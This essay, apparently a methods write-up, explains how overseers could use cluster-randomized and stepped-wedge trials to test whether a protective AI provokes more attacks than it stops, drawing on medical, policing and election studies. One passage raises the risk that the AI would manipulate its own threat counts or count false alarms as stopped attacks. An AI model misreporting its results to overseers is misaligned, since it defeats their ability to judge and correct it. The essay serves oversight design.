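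Men on finasteride had fewer prostate cancers overall but more aggressive ones. *A tale of two trials* describes a long dispute over whether the drug caused the aggressive cancers or made them easier for a biopsy to find. The drug's apparent benefit also depended on which biopsies researchers counted. *5-α reductase inhibitors and prostate cancer prevention* reports that the drug reduced cancers by only 9% when they counted just the biopsies prompted by abnormal tests. Similarly, a protective AI might stop so many routine attacks that people noticed more of the sophisticated ones. Protected regions would then report more sophisticated attacks even if no more had occurred.

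Scheduled inspections of every region, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm, would help in the same way as the final biopsies. The regions would have to agree to them in advance. About a quarter of the men in the finasteride trial declined the final biopsy, and critics have used the missing results to question the trial's findings.

The AI shouldn't count the threats itself. Apart from the risk of deliberate manipulation, even an honest AI would probably classify threats by the same rules it uses to decide when to act. It would then count its false alarms as real attacks that it had stopped.

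Results can depend heavily on who does the measuring. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent technicians to repeat the measurements at some of these plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit.

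For a random half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a fifth of their readings without notice. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both the old and new arrangements, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people. The plants responded by polluting less.

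Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The overseers of a protective AI could copy most of them by having an outside body with its own funding count the threats and a second team recheck a random sample. The people classifying each event should also not know which arm of the trial it came from.

A count can be made honestly and still measure the wrong thing. Crime researchers often count rearrests, but Liu and colleagues point out that these depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. They recommend checking whether a conclusion holds for several outcomes. For a protective AI, the most useful pair of outcomes would be attempted and completed attacks.

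### Attempts and completed harms

Interception reduces the number of attacks that succeed, whereas provocation increases the number that people attempt. Suppose ten regions without protection face a total of 100 attempted attacks a year, all of which succeed. With protection, the AI provokes another 75 attempts and blocks 105 (60%) of the resulting 175, so 70 succeed. That is 7 per region, as in the earlier example, and the AI again provoked 3 of them. The provocation shows up as a 75% rise in attempts, but a trial that counted only completed attacks would miss it because those fell by 30%.

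The number of attempts also reflects a net effect, because protection can deter attackers as well as provoke them. *Testing a rational choice model* (2005), a study of airline hijackings, found that metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints significantly reduced the rate of new attempts. A rise in attempts would therefore be evidence of provocation, but a fall wouldn't rule it out. Hiding the protection from attackers would remove most of the deterrence, but also any provocation that came from knowing about the AI. Attackers could still react to being blocked.

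A rise in attempts can also come from the same attackers trying more often. In the decoy experiment, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues searched recordings of the participants' screens for messages from EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows computers. They found 3,015 failure messages among people who faced decoys without being told, and about 1,100 in each of the other three arms. The same people had 93 success messages, compared with 235 in the arm with no decoys and no announcement. These differences were not statistically significant. People who didn't know about the decoys kept repeating attacks that could never work, often blaming themselves or their tools, and this may explain the extra failures.

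If a protective AI had this effect, counting attempts alone would make it seem to provoke attacks when it was only wasting attackers' time. The overseers should also count separate attackers or campaigns, as far as they can tell them apart.

The experimenters also have to decide when an attempt begins. Participants in every arm of the decoy experiment mentioned the EternalBlue flaw about equally often, but those facing decoys launched fewer attacks with it. Someone who counted only launches would conclude that the decoys had reduced attempts, although just as many people may have set out to attack. It is better to count an attempt from the earliest hostile act monitors can see in every arm, before the AI has had a chance to interfere.

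### How long to keep counting

Some effects of protection continue after the overseers withdraw it. Attackers the AI has already provoked may strike later, as criminals may have done in Cali after the soldiers left. Attackers it has deterred may stay away until they discover the protection is gone.

Suppose a region would have 10 successful attacks a year without the AI's protection. The AI blocks 4 and deters 2 but provokes 3 that it can't block, so 7 succeed. When the overseers withdraw protection, the 4 attacks that would have been blocked succeed too. At first the deterred attackers stay away and the provoked ones are still coming, so the yearly rate rises to 11. It falls to 8 once the provoked attackers have struck, then rises to 10 when the deterred attackers return. Protection therefore prevents 3 attacks a year, but the overseers would estimate 4 if they measured during the first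 period and 1 if they measured during the second.

The overseers should therefore decide in advance how long to wait before the main count begins, and record the date of every attack so that they can see whether the rate is still changing. They also need to allow for evidence that arrives late. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) notes that the usual sign of a fraudulent payment is a chargeback, a refund after the cardholder disputes the payment, which can take time to arrive. Similarly, an intruder who enters a power company's network in March might not cause a blackout until September. The overseers should attribute that attack to the arm the region was in when the intruder got in, and also record what protection the region had when the blackout began.

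Vikström, Ridder and Weidner (2017) point out in *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* that a lottery makes the groups comparable only at the moment of the draw, which becomes a problem in long follow-up. Suppose that by the second year most of the vulnerable unprotected regions have had a serious attack, while many vulnerable protected regions have not. The unprotected regions that haven't yet been attacked will then be unusually secure. If the overseers compare only the regions that haven't yet been attacked, protection could look harmful because it kept vulnerable regions safe for longer. They can avoid this mistake by counting every attack since the draw, in every region that entered it.

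## How would whole regions be assigned at random?

The overseers would randomly choose the regions where the AI's protection would be on and those where it would be off. Each region's assignment would apply throughout the region until the trial ended. Statisticians call this a cluster-randomized trial because each region is a cluster, a group assigned as a whole to one arm of the trial.

Tossing a coin for each protective action would give a much larger trial, since a protective AI might act thousands of times a year, but actions in the same region affect one another. Suppose the AI blocks an intruder at a power station on Monday, and on Tuesday the overseers withhold its response to an intrusion at the waterworks. Monday's defeat may have provoked the same gang to attack again. The waterworks' engineers may also have heard about the first attack and changed their passwords, which would reduce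 the damage from the second. Any damage on Tuesday would look like a result of withholding, even though Monday's protection may have provoked the attack. With separate coin tosses, the overseers can measure how each attack turns out, but not how many later attacks each action causes.

### Running the trial

The overseers first have to set the boundaries between regions. The best boundaries keep attackers, defences and news mostly on one side, so the edge of a power grid may be more useful than a provincial border. *Efficacy of attractive targeted sugar bait stations against malaria* reports a trial in Zambia in which researchers used a computer to sort households into 85 clusters of 250 to 350 and adjusted the boundaries with satellite images. They then dropped 15 clusters that were hard to reach, had many refusals or had little malaria. Overseers could also drop unsuitable regions, as long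 as they did so before the draw, but the results might not apply to the kinds of region they had left out.

Next they would group similar regions, because a single draw among all 200 could by chance put more of the dangerous ones in one arm. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*, tested whether observers reduced fraudulent voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. They sorted constituencies into sets of three with similar results in an earlier election, then randomly chose one from each set to receive observers. Matching on one characteristic leaves the others to chance, and in one set the constituency with observers had about 82,000 voters in 17 electoral areas, while another had 140,000 in eight. For a protective AI, it would be natural to pair regions by their number of recent attacks. *Reducing mosquito-borne disease transmission to humans*,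 a review of cluster trials, recommends matching on earlier risk and reports that differences between clusters had caused problems in several studies.

The overseers count each region in its assigned arm until the end, even if local officials break the rules. Suppose ten unprotected regions come under heavy attack and secretly switch the AI back on. If the overseers moved them to the protected arm, their attacks would be counted there and protection would look dangerous. Leaving them where they are makes the two arms more alike, as in Kansas City, but doesn't create a false difference between them.

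Finally, the overseers calculate one attack rate for each region and compare the 100 protected rates with the 100 unprotected ones. They shouldn't treat every attack as separate evidence, because 300 attacks by one gang on the same region mostly reflect that gang's behavior, not the effect of protection.

### How many regions the trial needs

A formula by Hayes and Bennett, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* restates, gives the number of regions needed in each arm:

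regions per arm = 1 + (z_a + z_b)² × [(r0 + r1)/y + k²(r0² + r1²)] / (r0 − r1)²

Here r0 and r1 are the yearly attack rates per region without and with protection, and y is the number of years the overseers watch each region. (z_a + z_b)² depends on how sure the overseers want to be. It is about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% statistical power) and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect.

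The remaining quantity, k, measures how much the true attack rates of regions in the same arm differ. It is the standard deviation of those rates divided by their average. If the average is 10 minor attacks a year and k is 0.25, the standard deviation is 2.5, so about two-thirds of regions have true rates between 7.5 and 12.5.

The first term in the square brackets comes from chance variation in the number of attacks, and the second from differences between regions. For a doubling of attacks with k = 0.25, the calculation is as follows.

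| | Minor attacks, one year | Serious attacks, 2.35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rates without and with protection | 10 and 20 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Chance, (r0 + r1)/y | 30 | 0.128 |
| Differences between regions, k²(r0² + r1²) | 31.25 | 0.003 |
| Squared effect, (r0 − r1)² | 100 | 0.01 |
| Regions per arm | 5.8, so 6 | 103.7, so 104 |

A dozen regions could therefore reveal a doubling of minor attacks within a year. Detecting a doubling of serious attacks would require 208 regions, slightly more than the 200 in the example, though using all 200 for about 2.4 years would also be enough. Catastrophic attacks are a hundred times rarer than serious ones, so detecting a doubling would require about 10,000 regions per arm over 2.35 years.

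The formula assumes that regions are independent of one another. If the same attackers can reach many regions, the true requirement is higher.

### Why more years can't replace more regions

Watching for longer shrinks the first term in the brackets, because random variation becomes smaller relative to the number of attacks as they accumulate, but it doesn't change the second term. For a doubling with k = 0.25, the second term alone requires 3.5 regions per arm, so the trial needs at least four per arm however long it lasts. If regions vary more, with k = 1, it needs at least 41. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10 attacks to 12 with k = 0.25, would need at least 31 regions per arm.

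Suppose a small trial protects three regions, and by chance they are the three most dangerous. With ten more years of data, the overseers could estimate those regions' high attack rates more precisely, but they still couldn't tell whether the protection or the random draw was responsible.

With the randomization test from the Cali trial, a comparison of six regions could never pass the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Six regions can be divided into two arms of three in only 20 ways. Even if protection did so much harm that the three protected regions had the three highest rates, two of the 20 draws would produce a gap that large, one in each direction, so the p-value could never fall below 0.1.

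### When protecting one region changes the danger in another

A spillover occurs when one region's assignment affects what happens in another. For example, attackers who find one region well defended may move to an unprotected one, and attackers provoked by the AI may retaliate in any region. Either reaction can make the comparison between arms misleading.

Suppose every region would have 10 attacks a year if the AI protected nobody, and the trial protects half of them.

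| What attackers do | Protected regions | Unprotected regions | Difference between arms | True change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to unprotected regions | 6 | 14 | −8 | 0 |
| Move to protected regions, perhaps for the challenge | 12 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| Retaliate everywhere | 15 | 15 | 0 | +5 |
| Retaliate only where there is no protection | 10 | 15 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Give up, so that all regions benefit | 6 | 8 | −2 | −3 |

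In the first row, protection seems to prevent eight attacks per region, but it has only moved them. The third and fourth rows matter most in a test for threat creation, because the AI causes more attacks in both but looks harmless in one and useful in the other. Only the second row would lead the overseers to accuse the AI of creating threats when it hadn't. The overseers could detect these errors from the last column, but they can't calculate it because the trial affects every region.

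An experiment in Bogotá suggests that attackers do move. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to get more police, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Police time roughly doubled on 756 streets for eight months, from 92 minutes a day to 169. They sorted the control streets by distance from the nearest treated one, because crime might move to streets within 250 metres but probably not to those more than 500 metres away.

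Blattman and colleagues estimated that the two measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets but raised crime across the whole city by about 800, or 2%. The 90% confidence interval for the citywide effect included zero, so crime may not have risen. The difference between types of crime was clearer. Property crime rose by an estimated 990 and violent crime fell by 177. They suggest that thieves who plan their crimes can go elsewhere, whereas someone stopped from acting violently in a moment of anger may not try again. Most of the attackers a protective AI would guard against would plan their attacks, so displacement is a serious concern.

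Spillovers can also hide an effect. In Ghana, party agents drove supporters around to register illegally, and could easily avoid a centre with an observer. Ichino and Schündeln sent observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas in 13 constituencies and to none in 26 other constituencies. Within the 13, registration grew by about 3.5 percentage points less in areas with observers, but each observer raised growth in other areas within five kilometres by about 2.7 points. When the researchers did not account for nearby observers, they could no longer detect any effect.

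### Drawing lots twice

Overseers can measure spillovers by drawing lots at two levels. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes this method, which Hudgens and Halloran set out in 2008. Overseers don't need to know which regions affect which, but the method assumes that the regions fall into groups that don't affect one another. Statisticians call this assumption partial interference.

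Suppose the 200 regions form 20 groups of ten, and attackers move freely within a group but never between groups. The first lottery sets how many regions in each group the AI will protect, for example none or eight. The second determines which eight. Suppose there are then 10 attacks per region in the groups with no protection. In the other groups, protected regions have 12 attacks each and unprotected ones have 18.

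| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Protected against unprotected regions in partly protected groups | 12 − 18 = −6 |
| Spillover | Unprotected regions in partly protected groups against regions in groups with no protection | 18 − 10 = +8 |
| Total | Protected regions against regions in groups with no protection | 12 − 10 = +2 |
| Overall | All regions in partly protected groups against regions in groups with no protection | 13.2 − 10 = +3.2 |

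Every region in the partly protected groups, including the protected ones, is worse off than it would be without the AI. Researchers who compared regions only within those groups would instead conclude that protection prevents six attacks per region.

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, used this design at Ghana's 2012 election. They randomly assigned 60 constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of the polling stations in the study, then chose the stations at random. Observers reduced voter intimidation wherever they were present. Their effect on other stations depended on how competitive the constituency was. In closely fought constituencies, intimidation at stations without observers was 24 percentage points more common at 50% coverage than at 30%, and 10 points more common at 80%. In party strongholds, it was 11 to 12 points less common at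 the two higher levels. Averaging over all constituencies would have hidden much of both effects.

Extra coverage did not change the total amount of intimidation in the closely fought constituencies, which is consistent with parties having moved it. Fraud followed a different pattern. EGAP's *Brief 11*, a summary of the research, reports that parties moved fraud very effectively within their strongholds, although Asunka and colleagues call their own evidence for this statistically weak. A protective AI might likewise displace one kind of attack and deter another, so the overseers should estimate spillovers separately for each kind.

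The 2012 trial had observers in every constituency. The organization that supplied the observers aimed to cover them all, and the researchers thought it would be neither practical nor appropriate to leave any out. They therefore had to use unobserved polling stations in low-coverage constituencies as their baseline, even though some intimidation might already have moved there. Overseers who refused to leave any group wholly unprotected would have the same problem. If the AI's first few actions provoked most of the retaliation, attacks would be high at every level of coverage and the spillover would seem small.

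Two lotteries also make the trial less precise. Spillover estimates compare groups, so the trial has 20 units for that purpose instead of 200. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyses how much efficiency the design can lose if there are no spillovers. Researchers have proposed a similar double lottery for vaccine trials, but *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* says it would add considerable complexity, and its authors knew of no field trial that had used it.

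### Buffer zones and larger clusters

A simpler remedy is to keep the arms apart. Because mosquitoes cross cluster boundaries, researchers in many malaria trials give everyone in a cluster the same treatment but count cases only in its core, leaving the strip around it as a buffer zone. *Estimating intervention effectiveness in trials of malaria interventions with contamination* explains that without a buffer zone, a treatment may look less effective than it is because it also protects people just over the boundary.

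Buffers can waste a lot of data. If each region is a square 100 kilometres across and the overseers ignore everything within 20 kilometres of the edge, the remaining core is 60 kilometres across and covers only 36% of the area. If attacks are spread evenly, detecting a doubling of serious attacks would then take 6.8 years instead of 2.4. People in the buffers of unprotected regions would go without protection throughout, even though attacks there would not be counted.

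It is also hard to know how wide a buffer should be. *Reducing mosquito-borne disease transmission to humans* says malaria-carrying mosquitoes can travel 10 kilometres a day. Leung (2023), in *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference*, cites an official American estimate that they usually stay within two kilometres of their breeding grounds. *Extension of efficacy range for targeted malaria-elimination interventions due to spillover effects*, a reanalysis of one trial, found that treatment reduced new malaria cases among untreated people up to one kilometre away, and the share of people infected up to three kilometres away. With such different estimates even for mosquitoes, overseers will struggle to say how far a provoked attacker might go.

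Leung points out that leaving out places near a boundary can bias the result, because they may differ from places in the middle. He proposes leaving out only those close to a cluster in the other arm, so an area on the border between two unprotected regions would still count. This keeps more data, but it works only if spillovers fade with distance. An online attacker can reach a distant region as easily as a neighboring one, so for such attackers a useful buffer would have to separate regions that use different software or face different gangs.

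The overseers could instead use fewer, larger clusters, so that more of the displacement happens inside a cluster. Leung proves that this reduces the bias from spillovers but makes the estimate less precise. His rule for choosing the number of clusters depends on how quickly spillovers fade with distance. He applies it to a trial that divided an Indian slum of 1.2 by 0.7 kilometres into 80 clusters. If spillovers shrink by three-quarters between 35 and 70 metres, the rule allows 78 clusters. If the same drop happens between 100 and 200 metres, it allows only 19.

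The Hayes–Bennett formula gives the time the running example would need with larger clusters. The times below are for detecting a doubling of serious attacks with all 200 regions, if k stays at 0.25.

| Regions in each cluster | Clusters per arm | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 4 | 17 |
| 50 | 2 | No length of time is enough |

If each cluster mixed safe and dangerous regions, the clusters would differ less from one another, so k would be smaller and the trial could be shorter. But with only two clusters per arm, six draws are possible, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of one in three.

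### When the whole world is one cluster

Some threats could cross any boundary between regions, however wide. A virus from a laboratory in one region could infect people in all 200 regions. In Merton's example of two nations that arm against each other, a war could reach every region on both sides, whether or not the AI was protecting it. The AI's mere existence might also lead rival governments to build new weapons, which would threaten protected and unprotected regions equally.

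The whole world is then a single cluster. The overseers could still toss a coin to decide whether to protect it, but there would be no second world to compare it with. Dividing the map into more regions wouldn't help, because all of them would share the same outcome. A double lottery wouldn't help either, because it needs several groups that don't affect one another.

A trial could still measure the AI's effect on local threats, but a good result would be weak evidence about its effect on global ones. Suppose protected regions had half as many break-ins at their power stations as unprotected ones, while the AI was driving an arms race that endangered everyone. The danger would rise by the same amount in both groups, so comparing them could not detect it.

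## How would protection be withdrawn in steps?

The trials described so far would withdraw protection from 100 regions on the same day. Overseers who thought that reckless could use a stepped wedge, in which every cluster starts in the same condition and groups of clusters then switch to the other condition in turn, in random order. In the running example, the AI protects all 200 regions during the first year. The overseers then withdraw protection from 40 more randomly chosen regions each year, until no region has it after five steps. If attacks surged in the first 40 regions, the overseers could stop while the other 160 still had protection.

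### Separating withdrawal from the passage of time

In this design, the unprotected years come later on average than the protected ones, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of withdrawal. For example, if minor attacks fell everywhere from 20 per region in the first year to 10 in the sixth, withdrawal could appear to reduce attacks even if the AI had no effect.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average over all region-years |
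|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with protection | 200 | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 | |
| Attacks in each | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | – | 17.3 |
| Regions without protection | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | |
| Attacks in each | – | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12.7 |

The two averages do not differ within any single year, but overseers who compared them across all years would conclude that the AI was adding nearly five attacks a year to every region it protected.

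Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, set out the usual way to deal with this:

outcome = mean + time effect + treatment effect + region effect + error

Y_ij = μ + β_j + θX_ij + α_i + e_ij

Here Y_ij is the number of attacks in region i in year j, and the mean, μ, is the background level of attacks. The time effect, β_j, is how much year j differs from a reference year in all regions, so it accounts for worldwide changes like the fall in the table. The region effect, α_i, accounts for lasting differences in danger between regions, which matter because some regions spend five years without protection and others only one. The error, e_ij, is the remaining chance variation. X_ij is 0 while a region has protection and 1 afterwards, so θ is the change that withdrawal causes. If θ is negative, attacks fell when protection stopped, and the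 AI was creating more threats than it prevented.

In one real trial, leaving out the time effect reversed the direction of the estimated effect. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, reanalysed a trial that trained ten teams of midwives to offer a procedure that can bring on labour. The training seemed to raise the odds that a woman had the procedure by 11% when the analysis left out the time effect, but to lower them by 22% when it was included. The estimate changed because the procedure was already becoming more common among teams not yet trained. Neither estimate was statistically significant. Hemming and colleagues reviewed 32 published stepped-wedge trials and found that only 17 had clearly allowed for time.

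### Withdrawing a service from hospital wards

Most researchers use the stepped wedge to introduce something new, but Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017) used it to withdraw an existing service in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*. Two hospitals in Melbourne provided physiotherapy, occupational therapy, speech therapy, dietary advice and social work at weekends, without good evidence that this helped. In 2014 the researchers began removing the weekend service from 12 wards, one ward a month at each hospital, in random order. This trial included 14,834 patients. A second trial, with 12,674 patients, then brought back a weekend service that staff and managers had redesigned, again ward by ward, except in one ward that had since closed.

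The hospitals wanted to know whether patients would be much worse off without the service, so the researchers ran a non-inferiority test. Hospital administrators and managers set the margin beforehand, which was the most deterioration they would tolerate. The researchers would call having no service "non-inferior" if the whole 95% confidence interval fell below the margin, but the result would be inconclusive if the interval crossed it. According to *Study protocol for two randomized controlled trials examining the effectiveness and safety* (Haines, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015), clinicians and researchers had first proposed much wider margins, which hospital management refused.

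The table gives the estimated change when patients had no weekend service. Positive numbers mean that they did worse without it.

| Outcome | Margin | First trial (old service removed) | Second trial (new service introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay, days | 1 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) | −1.6 (−2.0 to −1.1) |
| Stayed longer than expected, percentage points | 2 | 1 (−1 to 4) | −2 (−5 to −1) |
| Unplanned return within 28 days, percentage points | 2 | 1 (−1 to 3) | −1 (−2 to 1) |
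| Any adverse event, such as a fall or death, percentage points | 2 | 1 (−1 to 3) | −3 (−5 to −0.4) |

In the first trial, all four intervals crossed the margin, so the researchers could not tell whether removing the old service was acceptable. In the second, having no service was non-inferior to the new service on every outcome, and patients without it did better on three of the four. Two of those advantages were no longer statistically significant without an adjustment based on the previous two years' records, but the intervals stayed within the margins.

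Patients seemed to stay in hospital longer without the service in the first trial, but longer with it in the second. Haines and colleagues offer several explanations, which include the season and the age of the services. Much of the first trial's no-service period fell in winter, when hospitals admit more patients with infections. The old service had also been refined for years, while the new one was tested as soon as it was introduced. In both trials, though, patients stayed longer in whichever condition came second, which suggests that the change itself may have disrupted the wards. When the researchers excluded the first month after each ward lost the old service, the difference shrank from 1.3 days to 0.3, which was within the margin.

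A region that lost its protective AI would probably go through a similar disruption. Its engineers would have to take over work they had not done for years, so the attacks that succeeded in the first weeks might reflect their lack of practice more than the region's long-term risk without the AI.

Margins would also need to be set more carefully than in Melbourne. In the running example, 0.1% of unprotected regions suffer a catastrophic attack each year. A margin of two percentage points would allow that rate to rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

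### The exception rule

Staff in Melbourne could restore weekend care for an individual patient who was at risk without it. Clinicians at each hospital proposed the criteria for these exceptions in advance and had to support them with evidence. If a nurse or doctor thought a patient met one, a senior manager or a member of the project team checked the case and approved the visit. They approved 28 exceptions among about 13,700 patients without the service, 16 of them so that a physiotherapist could see someone who had fallen. Staff also made some weekend visits without approval.

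As further safeguards, the protocol excluded intensive care, coronary care, emergency and children's wards, and an independent committee at each hospital reviewed the results monthly to decide whether the first trial should stop. Even so, a third hospital never took part because of local opposition.

A trial of a protective AI could have a similar rule, under which the overseers switched protection back on for, say, an attack on a hospital's power supply. They would still count the region as unprotected, so exceptions would have to be rare. Exceptions would also remove the most serious attacks from the comparison, so the trial would provide the least evidence about the attacks that matter most. The Melbourne staff usually had hours to decide, but an attack on a power grid might be over before anyone could approve an exception.

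### Effects that grow after withdrawal

The Hussey–Hughes model has one treatment effect, so it assumes that withdrawal has its full effect at once and that this effect never changes. But attackers whom the AI deterred may take years to notice that the defences have gone.

In *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed that the standard estimate in such a case is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of time since the change, and that some of the weights can be negative. The table applies their formula to the five-step trial, assuming that lasting differences between regions account for half the variation in yearly counts.

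| Years since withdrawal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True extra attacks per region | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Average: 3 more |
| Weight in the standard estimate | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 | |
| Contribution to the estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | Estimate: 1.2 fewer |

Withdrawal here leads to an average of three extra attacks a year, but the standard analysis would show a fall of 1.2, so the overseers would accuse a useful AI of creating threats. The estimate is wrong because, late in the trial, the worldwide trend is calculated largely from regions that lost protection years earlier. If attacks there are still rising as deterrence wears off, the rise looks worldwide. The newly unprotected regions haven't had that rise, so withdrawal appears to have made them safer.

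For serious attacks, chance accounts for almost all the variation between regions, and the negative weights nearly disappear. But the first two years then get about 80% of the weight and the fifth year gets almost none, so the estimate would still miss an effect that develops slowly.

Kenny and colleagues reanalysed the first Melbourne trial and found signs of this problem. Under the standard model, patients stayed about 12% longer without the weekend service. When the researchers let the effect vary, it averaged about 26% and had reached 34% by the sixth month. That pattern doesn't fit well with a brief disruption followed by recovery. Haines and colleagues' analysis excluded the first month but still assumed a constant effect afterwards, so it could have missed a growing one. However, only two wards, one in each hospital, went six months without the service, so the evidence for the sixth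 month is limited.

Another reanalysed trial offered treatment to the sexual partners of infected people in Washington State. The estimated odds of infection with this intervention were 5% lower under the standard model but 17% higher under the alternative model. Both estimates were compatible with no effect.

The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each year since withdrawal. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and sometimes far larger. For long-term effects, it suggests considering a parallel trial instead, because that usually has much greater power. In the running example, only 40 regions reach a fifth year without protection, and by then no protected regions remain to compare them with.

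The effect might also depend on the date, for instance if a new hacking tool made protection more valuable from the fourth year onwards. Lee and colleagues (2024) show in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that an analysis can again produce an estimate with the wrong sign if it allows the effect to vary by date when it actually varies by time since the switch, or the reverse. Overseers would therefore need some idea of how attackers behave before choosing the analysis.

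### Putting protection back

In the usual stepped wedge, every cluster ends up with the new treatment. Hussey and Hughes point out that this may ease ethical concerns, since nobody loses anything during the trial. When the overseers withdraw protection in steps, every region ends up without it, which counts against the design.

The overseers could stop after four steps and let the last 40 regions keep their protection throughout. The fifth and last step would leave no region protected in the sixth year, so there would be no protected regions to compare with unprotected ones that year.

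The overseers could also restore protection in steps, as the second Melbourne trial restored a weekend service. This would provide a second test, because an effect that appears when protection is withdrawn should reverse when protection returns. But if the overseers waited until every region was unprotected and then restored protection to 40 regions a year, each region would go five years without it. They could shorten that time by rotating the withdrawal, so that 40 regions lose protection for one period and get it back when the next 40 lose theirs.

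Hussey and Hughes give a formula for the precision of all these designs. The table gives the resulting estimates of how long each design would take to detect a doubling of serious attacks, assuming 200 regions, 80% power, and that withdrawal has its full effect immediately.

| Design | Length of trial, years | Region-years without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, 100 regions in each arm | 2.4 | 240 |
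| Five steps, until no region has protection | 4.5 | 450 |
| Four steps, with 40 regions always protected | 3.75 | 300 |
| Rotation, with 40 regions unprotected at a time | 3.75 | 150 |

Withdrawing protection from everyone is the slowest option and exposes people the most. Rotation exposes them least, because no region spends more than nine months without protection. For the same reason, rotation can't detect anything that takes longer than nine months to appear.

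### Switching on and off repeatedly

The overseers could go further and switch each region's protection on and off many times, in a random order. Comparing each region with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between regions, and Hussey and Hughes note that such crossover trials need fewer clusters than parallel ones. This design would suit questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether blocking an intruder leads to another attempt within the hour.

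The main difficulty is carry-over, where one period's condition affects what happens in the next, as in the apparent rise in crime after the soldiers left the streets of Cali. Suppose protection doubles minor attacks from 10 to 20 a year, but the extra attacks it provokes take a month to arrive. The figures below are yearly rates for a region that alternates between the two conditions.

| Length of each period | Attacks while protected | Attacks while unprotected | Apparent effect of protection |
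|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 | 20 | Halves attacks |
| Six months | 18.3 | 11.7 | Raises attacks by 57% |
| Six months, ignoring the first month of each | 20 | 10 | Doubles attacks |

With monthly switching, the harmful AI looks protective. Ignoring the first month after each switch, known as a washout period, corrects this because provoked attackers in this example strike after exactly a month. If they took a year, the washout would have to last at least a year.

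Some effects of turning protection on or off persist after the switch is reversed. An attacker who mapped a region's network while protection was off still has the map when it returns, and a port that let its night guards go while protected may not rehire them for a six-month trial. Later periods with and without protection then no longer give a clean comparison of the AI with its absence, because the first switch has already changed the region. When such effects are likely, it is safer to assign each region to one condition and keep it there.

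### When the threat is disappearing

A stepped trial also depends on threats continuing to arrive until the later steps. In early 2015, researchers planning to test Ebola vaccines in Sierra Leone had to choose a design while cases were falling fast. Bellan, Pulliam and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical power and validity of Ebola vaccine trials in Sierra Leone*, projected cases in each district over six months and simulated a stepped-wedge trial, which vaccinated whole clusters in random order, and a trial that randomized individuals. The simulation code (Bellan, 2015) defaulted to 20 clusters of 300 people.

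| | Individually randomized | Stepped wedge |
|---|---|---|
| Power to detect a vaccine that is 90% effective | 49% to 89% | 6% to 26% |
| Loss of power if the trial starts a month late | 20% | 49% |

At best, the stepped wedge had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an excellent vaccine. It could also detect effects that weren't there, because cases were falling faster in some districts than in others, and a single time effect for the whole country can't correct for that difference. With standard models, the false positive rate reached 15% instead of the intended 5%. A randomization test, like the one in the Cali trial, avoided this.

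Part of the gap in power comes from randomizing individuals instead of clusters, which would rarely be possible for an AI that protects whole regions. The size of the gap therefore doesn't apply here, but the timing problem does. Suppose serious attacks across the 200 regions fell from 20 in the first year to 13, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Of these 51 attacks, the first 20 would happen before any region had lost protection, so they would provide no evidence about withdrawal, whereas a parallel trial would use them too.

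The individually randomized trial could also begin in the most dangerous places, whereas a stepped-wedge trial has to vaccinate clusters in random order. *Novel Ordered Stepped-Wedge Cluster Trial Designs for Detecting Ebola Vaccine Efficacy*, another simulation of the Sierra Leone outbreak, tested a compromise in which the vaccine reached clusters in order of predicted risk. Statistical power rose from 14–32% to 67–91%. Early and late clusters then differ systematically in risk, so the analysis has to separate the vaccine's effect from those differences.

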